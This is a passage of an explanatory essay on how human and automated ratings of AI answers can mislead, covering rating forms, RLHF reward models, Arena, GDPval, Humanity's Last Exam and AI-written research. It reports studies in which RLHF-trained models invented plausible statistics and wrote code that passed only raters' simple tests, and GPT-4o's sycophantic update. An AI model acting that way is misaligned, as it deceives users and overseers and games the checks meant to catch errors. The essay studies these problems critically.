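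Such bounds are often too wide to show which of two systems is better. In *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove*, Xu, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared product recommendation systems using data in which some customers' purchases couldn't be linked to the recommendations they had seen. They tightened the bounds with exact counts of how many people bought each item. For three pairs of personalised systems, the tighter bounds showed which was better in only 14 of 168 settings in the smaller group of customers, and in none of 81 in the larger group.

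Extra information can narrow the ranges more. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong had language models estimate customers' satisfaction from customer-service conversations. In tests that combined real conversations with simulated gaps in the ratings, this made the ranges about 89% narrower. The method assumes that, among customers with the same true rating and other recorded facts, the model's estimate is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating.

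But that method recovers the rating a person would have given, which is what the company wants to know when it measures satisfaction. That rating isn't what it wants to know about a medical answer, because a perfect reconstruction of Rater 52's missing rating would be another 4 for Answer B.

### How a rating of style becomes a verdict on the answer

A partial rating can be sensible when the rater gives it but misleading after the developer processes it. Suppose a form has space for only one overall score. A rater told to rate the parts she understands finds Answer B clear and well organised, and gives it a 4 for the writing. When the developer averages the scores, her 4 counts for the whole answer, including the advice to take ibuprofen.

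A form with separate fields lets raters leave blank what they can't judge, but averaging only the completed fields can still inflate the score. Suppose the form has fields for language, layout and safety, each scored from 1 to 5. A pharmacist gives Answer B a 5, a 4 and a 1, which average 3.3. A generalist gives the same 5 and 4 but leaves safety blank. If the developer averages the completed fields, the generalist's rating is 4.5, which is more than a point higher only because it omits safety.

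Comparing models by an average that leaves out blank ratings may reward the model whose content is hardest to check. Raters give a low safety score when they spot an error, but leave the score blank when they cannot assess the content. Reporting each quality separately, with its number of ratings, would show readers if, say, 1,000 people had judged the layout and only 60 the safety.

Forcing the generalist to fill in the safety field would make things worse. A rater's impression of one quality can affect their scores for others, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment with mismatched answers. A rater who likes the language may well give safety a good score too, and the dataset will then appear to contain a complete safety assessment.

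Partial judgements are even harder to detect in pairwise ratings. If two answers contain different medical advice and the rater can judge only the writing, she picks the better-written one. The developer records a preference for the whole answer, which also credits the medical advice she couldn't judge.

### How published evaluations count "cannot judge"

Researchers who let raters decline to judge have used different rules. In the Gemini fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues offered a "Can't confidently assess" option and a skip button, but asked raters to try to avoid both. They counted "Can't confidently assess" as an incorrect rating. This is reasonable for a study of how often raters reach a correct verdict, but it means that the 24.9% of ratings that weren't correct include both admissions of doubt and confident mistakes. Calculating the false approval rate would require separating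 the two.

Two studies of AMIE, Google's experimental AI system for medical consultations, left out "cannot rate" responses when summarising ratings. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), real patients in a primary care clinic rated their conversations with AMIE. The researchers report that most ratings were favourable on all but two items of one questionnaire, not counting patients who chose "Cannot rate / Does not apply / Agent did not perform this". On four items, over 20% of patients chose that option. These items covered whether AMIE had involved the patient in treatment decisions and provided an appropriate treatment plan, and whether the patient felt confident about the care and would be willing to return.

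The researchers explain that these items were less applicable to the setting, which is a good reason to exclude patients for whom a question made no sense. But the same option also covers patients who lacked the knowledge to judge a treatment plan and patients who reported that the system never provided one. The last group may be describing a fault, so excluding them removes possible faults from the results. On these four items, the worst-case range for the share of favourable ratings would be more than 20 percentage points wide.

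In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), actors playing patients rated AMIE by video, AMIE by text and primary care physicians by video. If an actor chose "N/A" for any of the three, the researchers excluded that case from the paired comparison. This prevents the kind of reversal in the invented example, where dropping noted ratings gave one model an easier test than the other. The comparison is fairer, but it covers only cases that the actors could rate in all three consultations. If the excluded cases are the difficult ones, the results may be weak evidence of which system handles them better.

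Rules that give zero for a refusal have the opposite effect. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models understand the small steps of an activity, also measures how well people do. Three people attempted each of 320 samples, and anyone who declared a question unanswerable got zero for it. The researchers set this rule in advance. They also recalculated the scores using only questions that most participants considered answerable, which they describe as a way to separate human inability from ambiguity in the benchmark. These people were answering questions rather than rating AI answers, but publishing both calculations would be just as useful for ratings. In the invented example, a reader who saw both 71.9% and 89.9% would know that the score depended heavily on the notes.

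Some ratings are missing because the question was faulty. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) asked six medical experts to mark open-ended answers and let them discard unclear or invalid questions. Of 1,200 annotations, the researchers dropped 167 for this reason and 16 because the label was missing. They also removed 184 from one expert whose verdicts on shared control questions didn't match the others', and set aside 90 control ratings, leaving 743. Discarding an outdated exam question makes sense because no answer to it has a clear gold label, but a question in a field the rater doesn't know still has a right answer, so discarding it would be much harder to justify.

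Researchers also need a rule for unfinished work. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) kept the completed comparisons of evaluators who stopped halfway, and dropped ratings completed in under 10 seconds. The 10-second cutoff catches people who click without reading, but it wouldn't have caught Rater 52, who read Answer B with some care. *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (2024) kept participants who had skipped some questions, so the number of ratings differs slightly between questions.

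No single rule suits all of these purposes, but the choice can greatly affect the score. In the invented example, counting the noted ratings as failures rather than dropping them changes the score by 18 points, much more than the usual gap between competing models. A published score is hard to interpret unless the developer reports how many ratings were incomplete and how it handled them.

### What Google has made public about the notes

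The press reported the instruction to leave a note, but Google has not publicly explained how it combined ratings with and without notes. It may have dropped the ratings with notes, given them less weight, counted them like any others, or sent the answers to specialists. The reports also don't include how many ratings had notes, how often raters approved an answer while admitting that they couldn't judge it, or whether the note was a checkbox that a computer could count or a written comment that someone had to read. Outsiders therefore can't tell which row of the table above is closest to Google's practice.

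The Google DeepMind study of Gemini's answers by Jain and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because its raters were Prolific participants in an experiment. It does show that a team can record raters' doubt without using it. After each verdict, raters indicated how confident they were, from "not at all" to "completely", but the researchers left these ratings out of their analysis.

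## What happens when models are trained on such ratings

A developer who finds gold labels can correct a misleading average rating, but training on the ratings is harder to undo because it has already changed how the model answers.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026) explains that a developer first trains a model to respond to users' questions. The developer uses people's ratings only after that, through a reward model, which gives any answer a single number.

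### From a choice to a number

The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores it gives to answers A and B. The standard assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that

P(a rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers B is 50%. The chance rises to 70% if B's score is higher by 0.85, and to 90% if it is higher by 2.2. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

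Suppose ten people compare the two answers to the warfarin question. Three are pharmacists, who choose Answer A. The other seven have no medical training, choose Answer B, and add a note that this isn't their field. The training data then contain seven pairs in which B is preferred and three in which A is. The best fit to these pairs alone scores B, the dangerous answer, 0.85 higher than A.

The formula has no term for the notes, so they make no difference unless the developer uses them before training. If the developer removed the seven ratings with notes, the remaining three would all favour A.

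### Pipelines that keep some of the doubt

A rating form can collect more information than is used to train the reward model. In an interface Anthropic used in 2022, raters could write notes about a conversation and use an eight-point scale to show how strongly they preferred one answer. According to Lambert, Anthropic reduced this scale to a two-way choice when it trained the reward model.

Meta kept more of the information for Llama 2 (2023). It trained its reward model to leave a wider margin between two answers' scores when raters saw a clearer difference between the answers. Lambert reports that Meta dropped this margin for Llama 3. *Legend* (2024), which followed Meta's approach to labelling, gave raters three options, the lowest being "Negligibly Better/Unsure". A pharmacist who found two answers about drugs equally good would choose that option, and so would a rater who didn't know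 enough about the drugs to judge.

If the seven lay raters had all ticked "unsure" and the developer counted each as half a vote for each answer, A would get 6.5 votes out of 10. The reward model would then learn that A is only slightly better, although everyone who knew the subject chose it. An "unsure" rating should carry no weight because, unlike "equally good", it gives no information about the answers. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer doesn't solve this either, because Rater 52 might well have found B much better.

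Some researchers keep the disagreement between raters when they train reward models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains the models on how several raters' choices split, and has them predict a spread as well as a score. The experiments used four public datasets and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the warfarin example, this method would preserve the seven-to-three split but, like any vote count, would not show which raters chose which answer.

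Another approach is to look for raters whose answers contain little information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of a *non-attitude* from survey research. People often answer a question without having an opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changes the distribution of answers. The paper suggests testing whether raters give the same verdict when they see an item again, and excluding or giving less weight to those who don't. In two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

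That is a big effect, but these were judgements about values. A consistency test would catch a rater who guesses at random about warfarin, but not Rater 52, who would probably give Answer B a 4 again if asked next week.

It is hard to know how many developers do any of this. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

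### Why shared mistakes are worse than random ones

RLHF can tolerate some bad ratings. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated raters who chose the wrong answer between 5% and 38% of the time. Reward models got worse as the error rate rose, and the standard Bradley-Terry model outperformed a classification-based alternative only when fewer than 10% of the ratings were wrong.

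But the simulated raters were most likely to err when two answers were nearly equal in quality, and they were still right more often than not. A reward model can recover the correct order from enough such ratings. When most raters prefer the dangerous answer, however, more ratings only strengthen the mistake, as they do in majority voting.

The last step of RLHF then trains the model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In a hypothetical case, raters approve 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones when the prose is plain, but 95% and 85% when it is polished. If the reward model has learned these rates as its scores, a model that starts with a plain wrong answer can gain 50 points by getting the facts right, or 55 points by polishing the prose and leaving the mistake in.

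Training will tend to reinforce whichever improvement turns up more often in the model's answers, and if the model lacks the relevant fact, this will usually be better writing rather than greater accuracy. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, with a smaller gain in capability, so one would expect it to improve writing most easily. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits this effect but applies to both kinds of improvement.

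Developers also repeat the process. They prefer to collect ratings on answers from a recent version of the model, because those resemble the answers that the next round of training will change. If the first round made wrong answers more polished, raters in the second round will find them harder to spot. Developers then train the next reward model on ratings that include these false approvals, and the same problem can continue in later rounds.

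### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They distinguished three rewards. The first is whether an answer is correct, which is what the developer wants. The second is whether a person with limited time approves it. The third is an automatic substitute for human approval, used in training because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.

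The study used two tasks in which answers could be checked against a trusted standard. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answer. In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

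The models were Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, both released in 2023 and small by that year's standards. For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, the training instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in its set.

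The raters were 35 freelancers from Upwork, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes for each question and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. None of the raters knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. The researchers had already removed applicants who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with everything the model wrote.

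After training, people approved more answers, but the models were barely more often correct.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

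The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, raters did worse than chance on the trained model's answers. Their effort didn't drop after RLHF. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual raters in the three settings, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

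### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before RLHF, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers. One argument started by defending the first option and ended by supporting the second. After RLHF, its arguments defended one option throughout. The model had already invented quotations and evidence before training, but some of these were irrelevant nonsense. After training, it invented plausible statistics, and one rater approved a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. In other cases it quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so a rater who looked up the quotation could still be misled.

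After training, the wrong programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled conditions, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first one a student tried. The program from after training passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

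Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models did become more accurate, and the false approval rate rose much less. On the reading task, the models' explanations were often so unconvincing that raters chose "unsure". Training therefore improved different things depending on the reward.

The payment scheme makes the student raters' confidence hard to interpret. They rated their confidence that an answer was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. For programs, students who claimed certainty earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who chose 25% or 75% earned $4 or $2, and those who chose 50% earned $2. Claiming certainty therefore paid best at any level of knowledge, and even a student who had no idea would earn $5 on average by doing so. The researchers deliberately discouraged "50%" and warn against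 treating the confidence ratings as probabilities. The scheme probably turned some doubts into approvals, but it was the same before and after RLHF, so it can't easily explain the increase.

The paper leaves open whether the effect would be as large with bigger models, more time or more knowledgeable raters. Three minutes is very little for a 5,000-token passage, and ten students are a small group.

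### The missing stories

The reading experiment has a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) wanted to build on the study. When they ran its code, the models they trained answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They found that the code had cut off the passages after a few hundred tokens during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models scored arguments about a story without seeing any of its text. The model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward models had little basis for judging whether its answers were correct.

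The critics then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they took the passage away again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

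A developer would normally make sure that a model could read the text it was answering questions about, which undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces the effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

The critics repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Their model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody asked raters whether those answers had become more convincing. A model can become more accurate and still have a higher false approval rate. For programming, the critics found that the code had cut off about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't test how much this mattered.

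The flaw also makes the experiment more relevant to raters who can't verify an answer. A reward model that scores an argument without the story is in much the same position as Rater 52, who judges advice about warfarin without knowing what warfarin does. Wen, the paper's first author, defended the omission by saying that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Critics reply that those judges had other information to help them, and that the paper never mentions the omission, which it should have. The original result is still reasonable evidence about what happens when the reward model can't detect errors, and the corrected one shows how much can improve when it has the story.

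### Newer results and automatic checks

Other recent work points in the same direction, though it measures different things. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its responses got a perfect rating of 5, an increase of 48%. In a test about products for sale, unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and *paltering* (misleading someone with statements that are literally true) also became more common. These are faults of language, so the result doesn't show how many more wrong answers people would accept. Zhu and colleagues' tests of Tulu 3.1 come closer to measuring that, but they mostly used language models as raters.

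The larger change since 2024 is that developers no longer rely on human preferences for everything. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on code. Lambert lists it beside RLHF as a separate stage of training. A polished proof with the wrong final number gets no reward, even if a rater might have liked it. In much of mathematics and programming, lay raters therefore no longer judge correctness.

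Automatic checks can still reward bad answers if they test too little. Wen's automatic programming reward used only two easy tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed such tests. Checking only the final answer also misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct one. *ContextRL* (2026) examined about 230,000 responses from one pass of training a model on questions with images. In 8.9% of them, the final answer matched the known solution but the reasoning was faulty, according to a reward model that had more information about each question.

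No program can test whether Answer B is correct. A developer could check whether it mentions the interaction between the two drugs, but someone who knows about the interaction would have to write that check. The same is true of much legal and medical advice, where training still depends on how a person, or a model imitating one, rates the answer.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning its answers were too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

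The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It calls its explanation an early assessment, and it changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

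Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good. But some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it at the time. OpenAI launched the model because it gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' vague worry, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

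The trial could hardly have been an independent check, because OpenAI writes that such trials use thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, the same sort of feedback it had just added to the training. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, a model trained on those ratings will agree with them more, and a trial that counts thumbs-ups will then show an improvement.

These were users saying whether they liked a reply, not hired raters judging cardiology, and most of them were presumably right about what they liked. But they couldn't easily tell from one pleasant reply whether the advice was good for them. The testers' remark, like a rater's disclaimer note, expressed a doubt in words alongside a favourable score. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over such doubts even when the user trials look good.

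## What unverified ratings do to claims about capability

OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence that its GPT-4o update was ready. People also use ratings to claim that a model is the best on the market, or that it matches professionals. How credible such a claim is depends on who rated the answers and what those raters could check.

### Votes from anyone, on anything

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor asks any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Visitors need no qualifications, and many presumably ask because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks about ibuprofen and warfarin is in much the same position as Rater 52.

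The site's strengths are that voters can't see names, so they can't favour a famous one, and that they bring questions they care about. But Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *UQ*, a project on unsolved questions, that users' questions tend to be easy and common, and that people with something to gain can manipulate unmoderated votes.

Arena estimates each model's score with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models. To control for style, it adds a term for the visible differences between two answers:

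P(a voter prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(B) − s(A) + g·d))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the models' scores, d is how much longer or more heavily formatted B's answer is, and g is how strongly voters reward that. The scores then compare the models as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Arena's control for length and formatting removes the advantage of padding and bullet points, but a confident mistake keeps its advantage because Arena can't count errors the way it counts headings. The control can also overcorrect. If one answer about warfarin is longer because it lists the warning signs of bleeding, the control may attribute some of that merit to length and give the better model too low a score.

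Arena's expert category keeps only votes on questions that seem to need specialist knowledge. People who can phrase such a question probably know more than the average visitor. But the filter is not based on the voter's training, and even a cardiologist is likely to ask about something she isn't sure of.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that some large companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena before choosing one to release, including Meta, which tested 27 before Llama 4. Arena replied that any developer may submit unreleased models, and that it isn't unfair to the others if one company tests more.

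Testing many versions can raise a score even if none is better than the rest. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each version's score by 10 points in either direction, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. Fresh votes after the release would correct this, but they wouldn't remove the benefit of having learned what Arena's voters like.

A high rank on Arena is evidence that visitors preferred a model's answers when they asked questions of their own choosing. This is useful for everyday requests, since the person who asked for a wedding speech is the best judge of whether they like it. But the rank is weak evidence that the model's medical answers are correct.

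### Specialists comparing finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) uses better-qualified judges. It covers tasks from 44 occupations, each asking for a piece of work such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals from the same occupation compared a model's version with a human professional's, without being told which was which.

Two specialists who compared the same pair agreed 71% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, from September 2025. Specialists judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and newer models have probably passed that.

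A lawyer can catch errors in a brief that an Arena visitor would miss, so these results deserve more weight. But the lawyer is still comparing two briefs without verifying either, so one can win even if both misstate the law. OpenAI also noted that Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, so specialists' verdicts, too, mix layout with accuracy. Judges may also guess the source when it is hidden, as the doctors in Hannover showed.

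These percentages count ties in the model's favour, and a high figure can hide rare but serious failures. A hospital would want to know what was wrong with the care plans that lost. A figure of 70.9% means that specialists rated the model's work at least as good in that share of comparisons. It doesn't mean that the model can do 70.9% of a professional's job, because a job also includes working out what the task is.

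### An exam with unchecked answers

Someone who doesn't know the subject can mark an exam using an answer key, but somebody has to check the key. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and other people with graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the organisers (the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI) and the contributors, describes how they built it.

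Contributors first tried their questions on leading models. Out of more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to human reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields. These reviewers mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines, for instance whether it was precise and had a single short answer. The organisers did not expect them to verify the full accuracy of each solution.

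Filtering for questions that models get "wrong" also collects questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong official answer. If the models solve 80% of the other 950, 190 of those remain after filtering. The models will rarely match a wrong official answer, so nearly all of the 50 remain too. The share of questions with a wrong official answer therefore rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240).

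In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used independent specialists and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The original experts had spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

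The organisers replied with lower figures. Before the release, they had students from top American universities fully solve two samples of 200 questions. The students, the organisers and the questions' authors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After revisions, the organisers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several reviewers per question, found a rate of about 18%. That rate would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. The organisers say this method and its result are close to FutureHouse's.

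They have a point about single reviewers. In several cases one reviewer knew of something that settled the matter, such as a paper from decades ago, and the others didn't. Some questions also draw on the contributor's own experiments, so the published literature may not cover them or may be out of date. And some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, which an auditor looking for a fully correct answer may reject.

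But nobody else can check an answer that rests on someone's unpublished experiment. The question writers also had reasons to defend their questions, since an accepted question brought co-authorship and possibly a prize of up to $5,000. Even by the organisers' own estimate, experts dispute nearly one in five answers in these subjects.

Wrong answer keys mostly make models look less capable than they are. HLE's organisers used a language model, o3-mini, to mark the answers, and told it only to compare them with the official ones, not to solve the problem. A correct answer therefore counts as a mistake when the official answer is wrong. If the disputed 18% of official answers were all wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 82% on those subjects. A model that scored much higher would have to share the contributors' mistakes or have seen the answers.

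Errors in the answer key matter less for the models in the 2026 article. GPT-5 scored 25.3% on the full set and missed the other 74.7%. Even if the disputed 15.4% of answers were all wrong and GPT-5 had answered those questions correctly, this would explain only about a fifth of its misses. The problem grows as models improve, because a larger share of their remaining "mistakes" comes from errors in the key.

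FutureHouse has released a smaller, vetted set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, and the organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep correcting and extending. Scores on different versions aren't directly comparable, so a claim about HLE should name the version. The organisers say that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions that can be checked, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research.

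### Questions that nobody has answered

Research questions have no answer key, so nobody can look up whether a model's answer is right. For *UQ*, Nie and colleagues selected 500 clear, difficult and popular questions from about 3 million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Most are about science or technology, but some ask about history or the title of a half-remembered novel.

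The researchers couldn't have specialists read every answer, so they had language models screen them first. They reasoned that a model may recognise a good answer it couldn't have produced. On questions from HLE, OpenAI's o3 answered only about 20% correctly but judged other models' answers correctly about 65% of the time.

The strictest screen combined two models, each of which checked an answer repeatedly for consistency with the question, factual and logical errors, and overall correctness. Both had to approve it. The researchers tested this on 500 answers to HLE questions, and their percentages correspond to these counts:

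| Answer | Passed the screen | Failed the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16 | 49 |
| Wrong | 24 | 411 |

The screen was right about 85.4% of the answers, which sounds good until one notices that rejecting all 500 would have been right 87% of the time. Its false approval rate was only 5.5% (24 of 435), far below those of the human raters in Wen's experiments. Yet 60% of the answers that it passed were wrong, because there were so few correct answers to find. The harder the questions, the less a pass is worth, even if the screen itself stays the same. (HLE's own wrong keys make these counts a little uncertain.)

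On the unsolved questions, 144 answers passed a similar screen. People with relevant knowledge, or the person who had asked the question, managed to check 91 of them and accepted 10, six of which were in mathematics. Many of the rejected answers cited references that don't exist, which someone who didn't understand the question could often have discovered by searching patiently online.

The best model passed the screen on 15% of the questions. Only about one in nine of the checked answers were correct, so claiming that the model had solved 15% of the questions would have been badly wrong. The researchers therefore rank models by the answers that people have verified. They also found that the ranking changed unpredictably depending on the screen used, like the rank reversals described earlier.

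The screen also rejects correct answers. In the HLE test it discarded 49 of the 65 correct ones. If it did the same on the unsolved questions, the models solved more of them than anyone noticed. In a check of 100 answers from four models, human reviewers accepted only one, which the screen had also passed. One correct answer is too few to estimate what share of them the screen discards.

The models date from 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can solve. But the same difficulty would arise with a newer model, and its wrong answers might be harder to reject.

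### Research marked by the people who asked the question

A whole research paper is harder to judge than a single answer. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences and reported the acceptances. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why these acceptances are weak evidence of capability. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to examine the main arguments but doesn't ask them to verify every line.

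A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that are accepted. If a poor paper has a 15% chance of acceptance, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of ten such papers will be accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues instead chose raters who had spent months on the same questions as the AI. They took the research questions from two papers that were not yet public and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computers for experiments. The agent had to write a paper worthy of a top conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

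The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). The second paper was about detecting when a model receives data unlike the data it was built for. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found none useful and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". Someone who didn't know which other signals there were to try could easily have accepted the conclusion.

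The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so they could have been too harsh. But both said that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own, which makes it less likely that they were rejecting an unfamiliar idea. They also named specific faults, such as small, hand-picked datasets and conclusions that went beyond the experiments. A second run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, failed in much the same ways.

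The agents had also asked AI reviewers for feedback. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether it recognised bad papers or would have rejected any paper. A tool that rejects everything never approves a bad paper, so one can detect this flaw only by testing it on good papers.

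Two papers are a tiny sample, and in-depth grading takes specialists days. Apart from a few logistical fixes, the agents did all the engineering without human help, and they produced some minor findings that interested the reviewers. So the study supports the conclusion that these agents could carry out experiments but failed to answer two particular research questions. It would be wrong to conclude that AI can't do research, especially as the researchers plan to test newer models.

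### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Answers in mathematics ought to be easier to verify, because a proof is either valid or not. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they include claims about several famous problems, some open for decades. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has reportedly not endorsed the findings.

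Corrections began within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* relays a report by Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two were also affected. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

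It isn't clear who noticed the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The difference matters because an internal audit could in principle cover all the papers, whereas outside experts will mostly read those that interest them.

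Of the 722 manuscripts, 17 (2.4%) had been withdrawn or revised by then. This counts only problems that someone had found and OpenAI had acted on, so it isn't the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Some specialists have struggled to judge the manuscripts at all. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive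 about the ones he looked at, which he thought did better at citing other authors.

An unreadable proof can still be correct, so a specialist who rejects one because it is badly written is also judging by surface cues, which in this case count against the model. Rejecting it may be a sensible way to save time, since most unreadable proofs from strangers are presumably wrong. But the rejection doesn't show that the theorem is false, and counting such rejections as failures would understate what the model can do.

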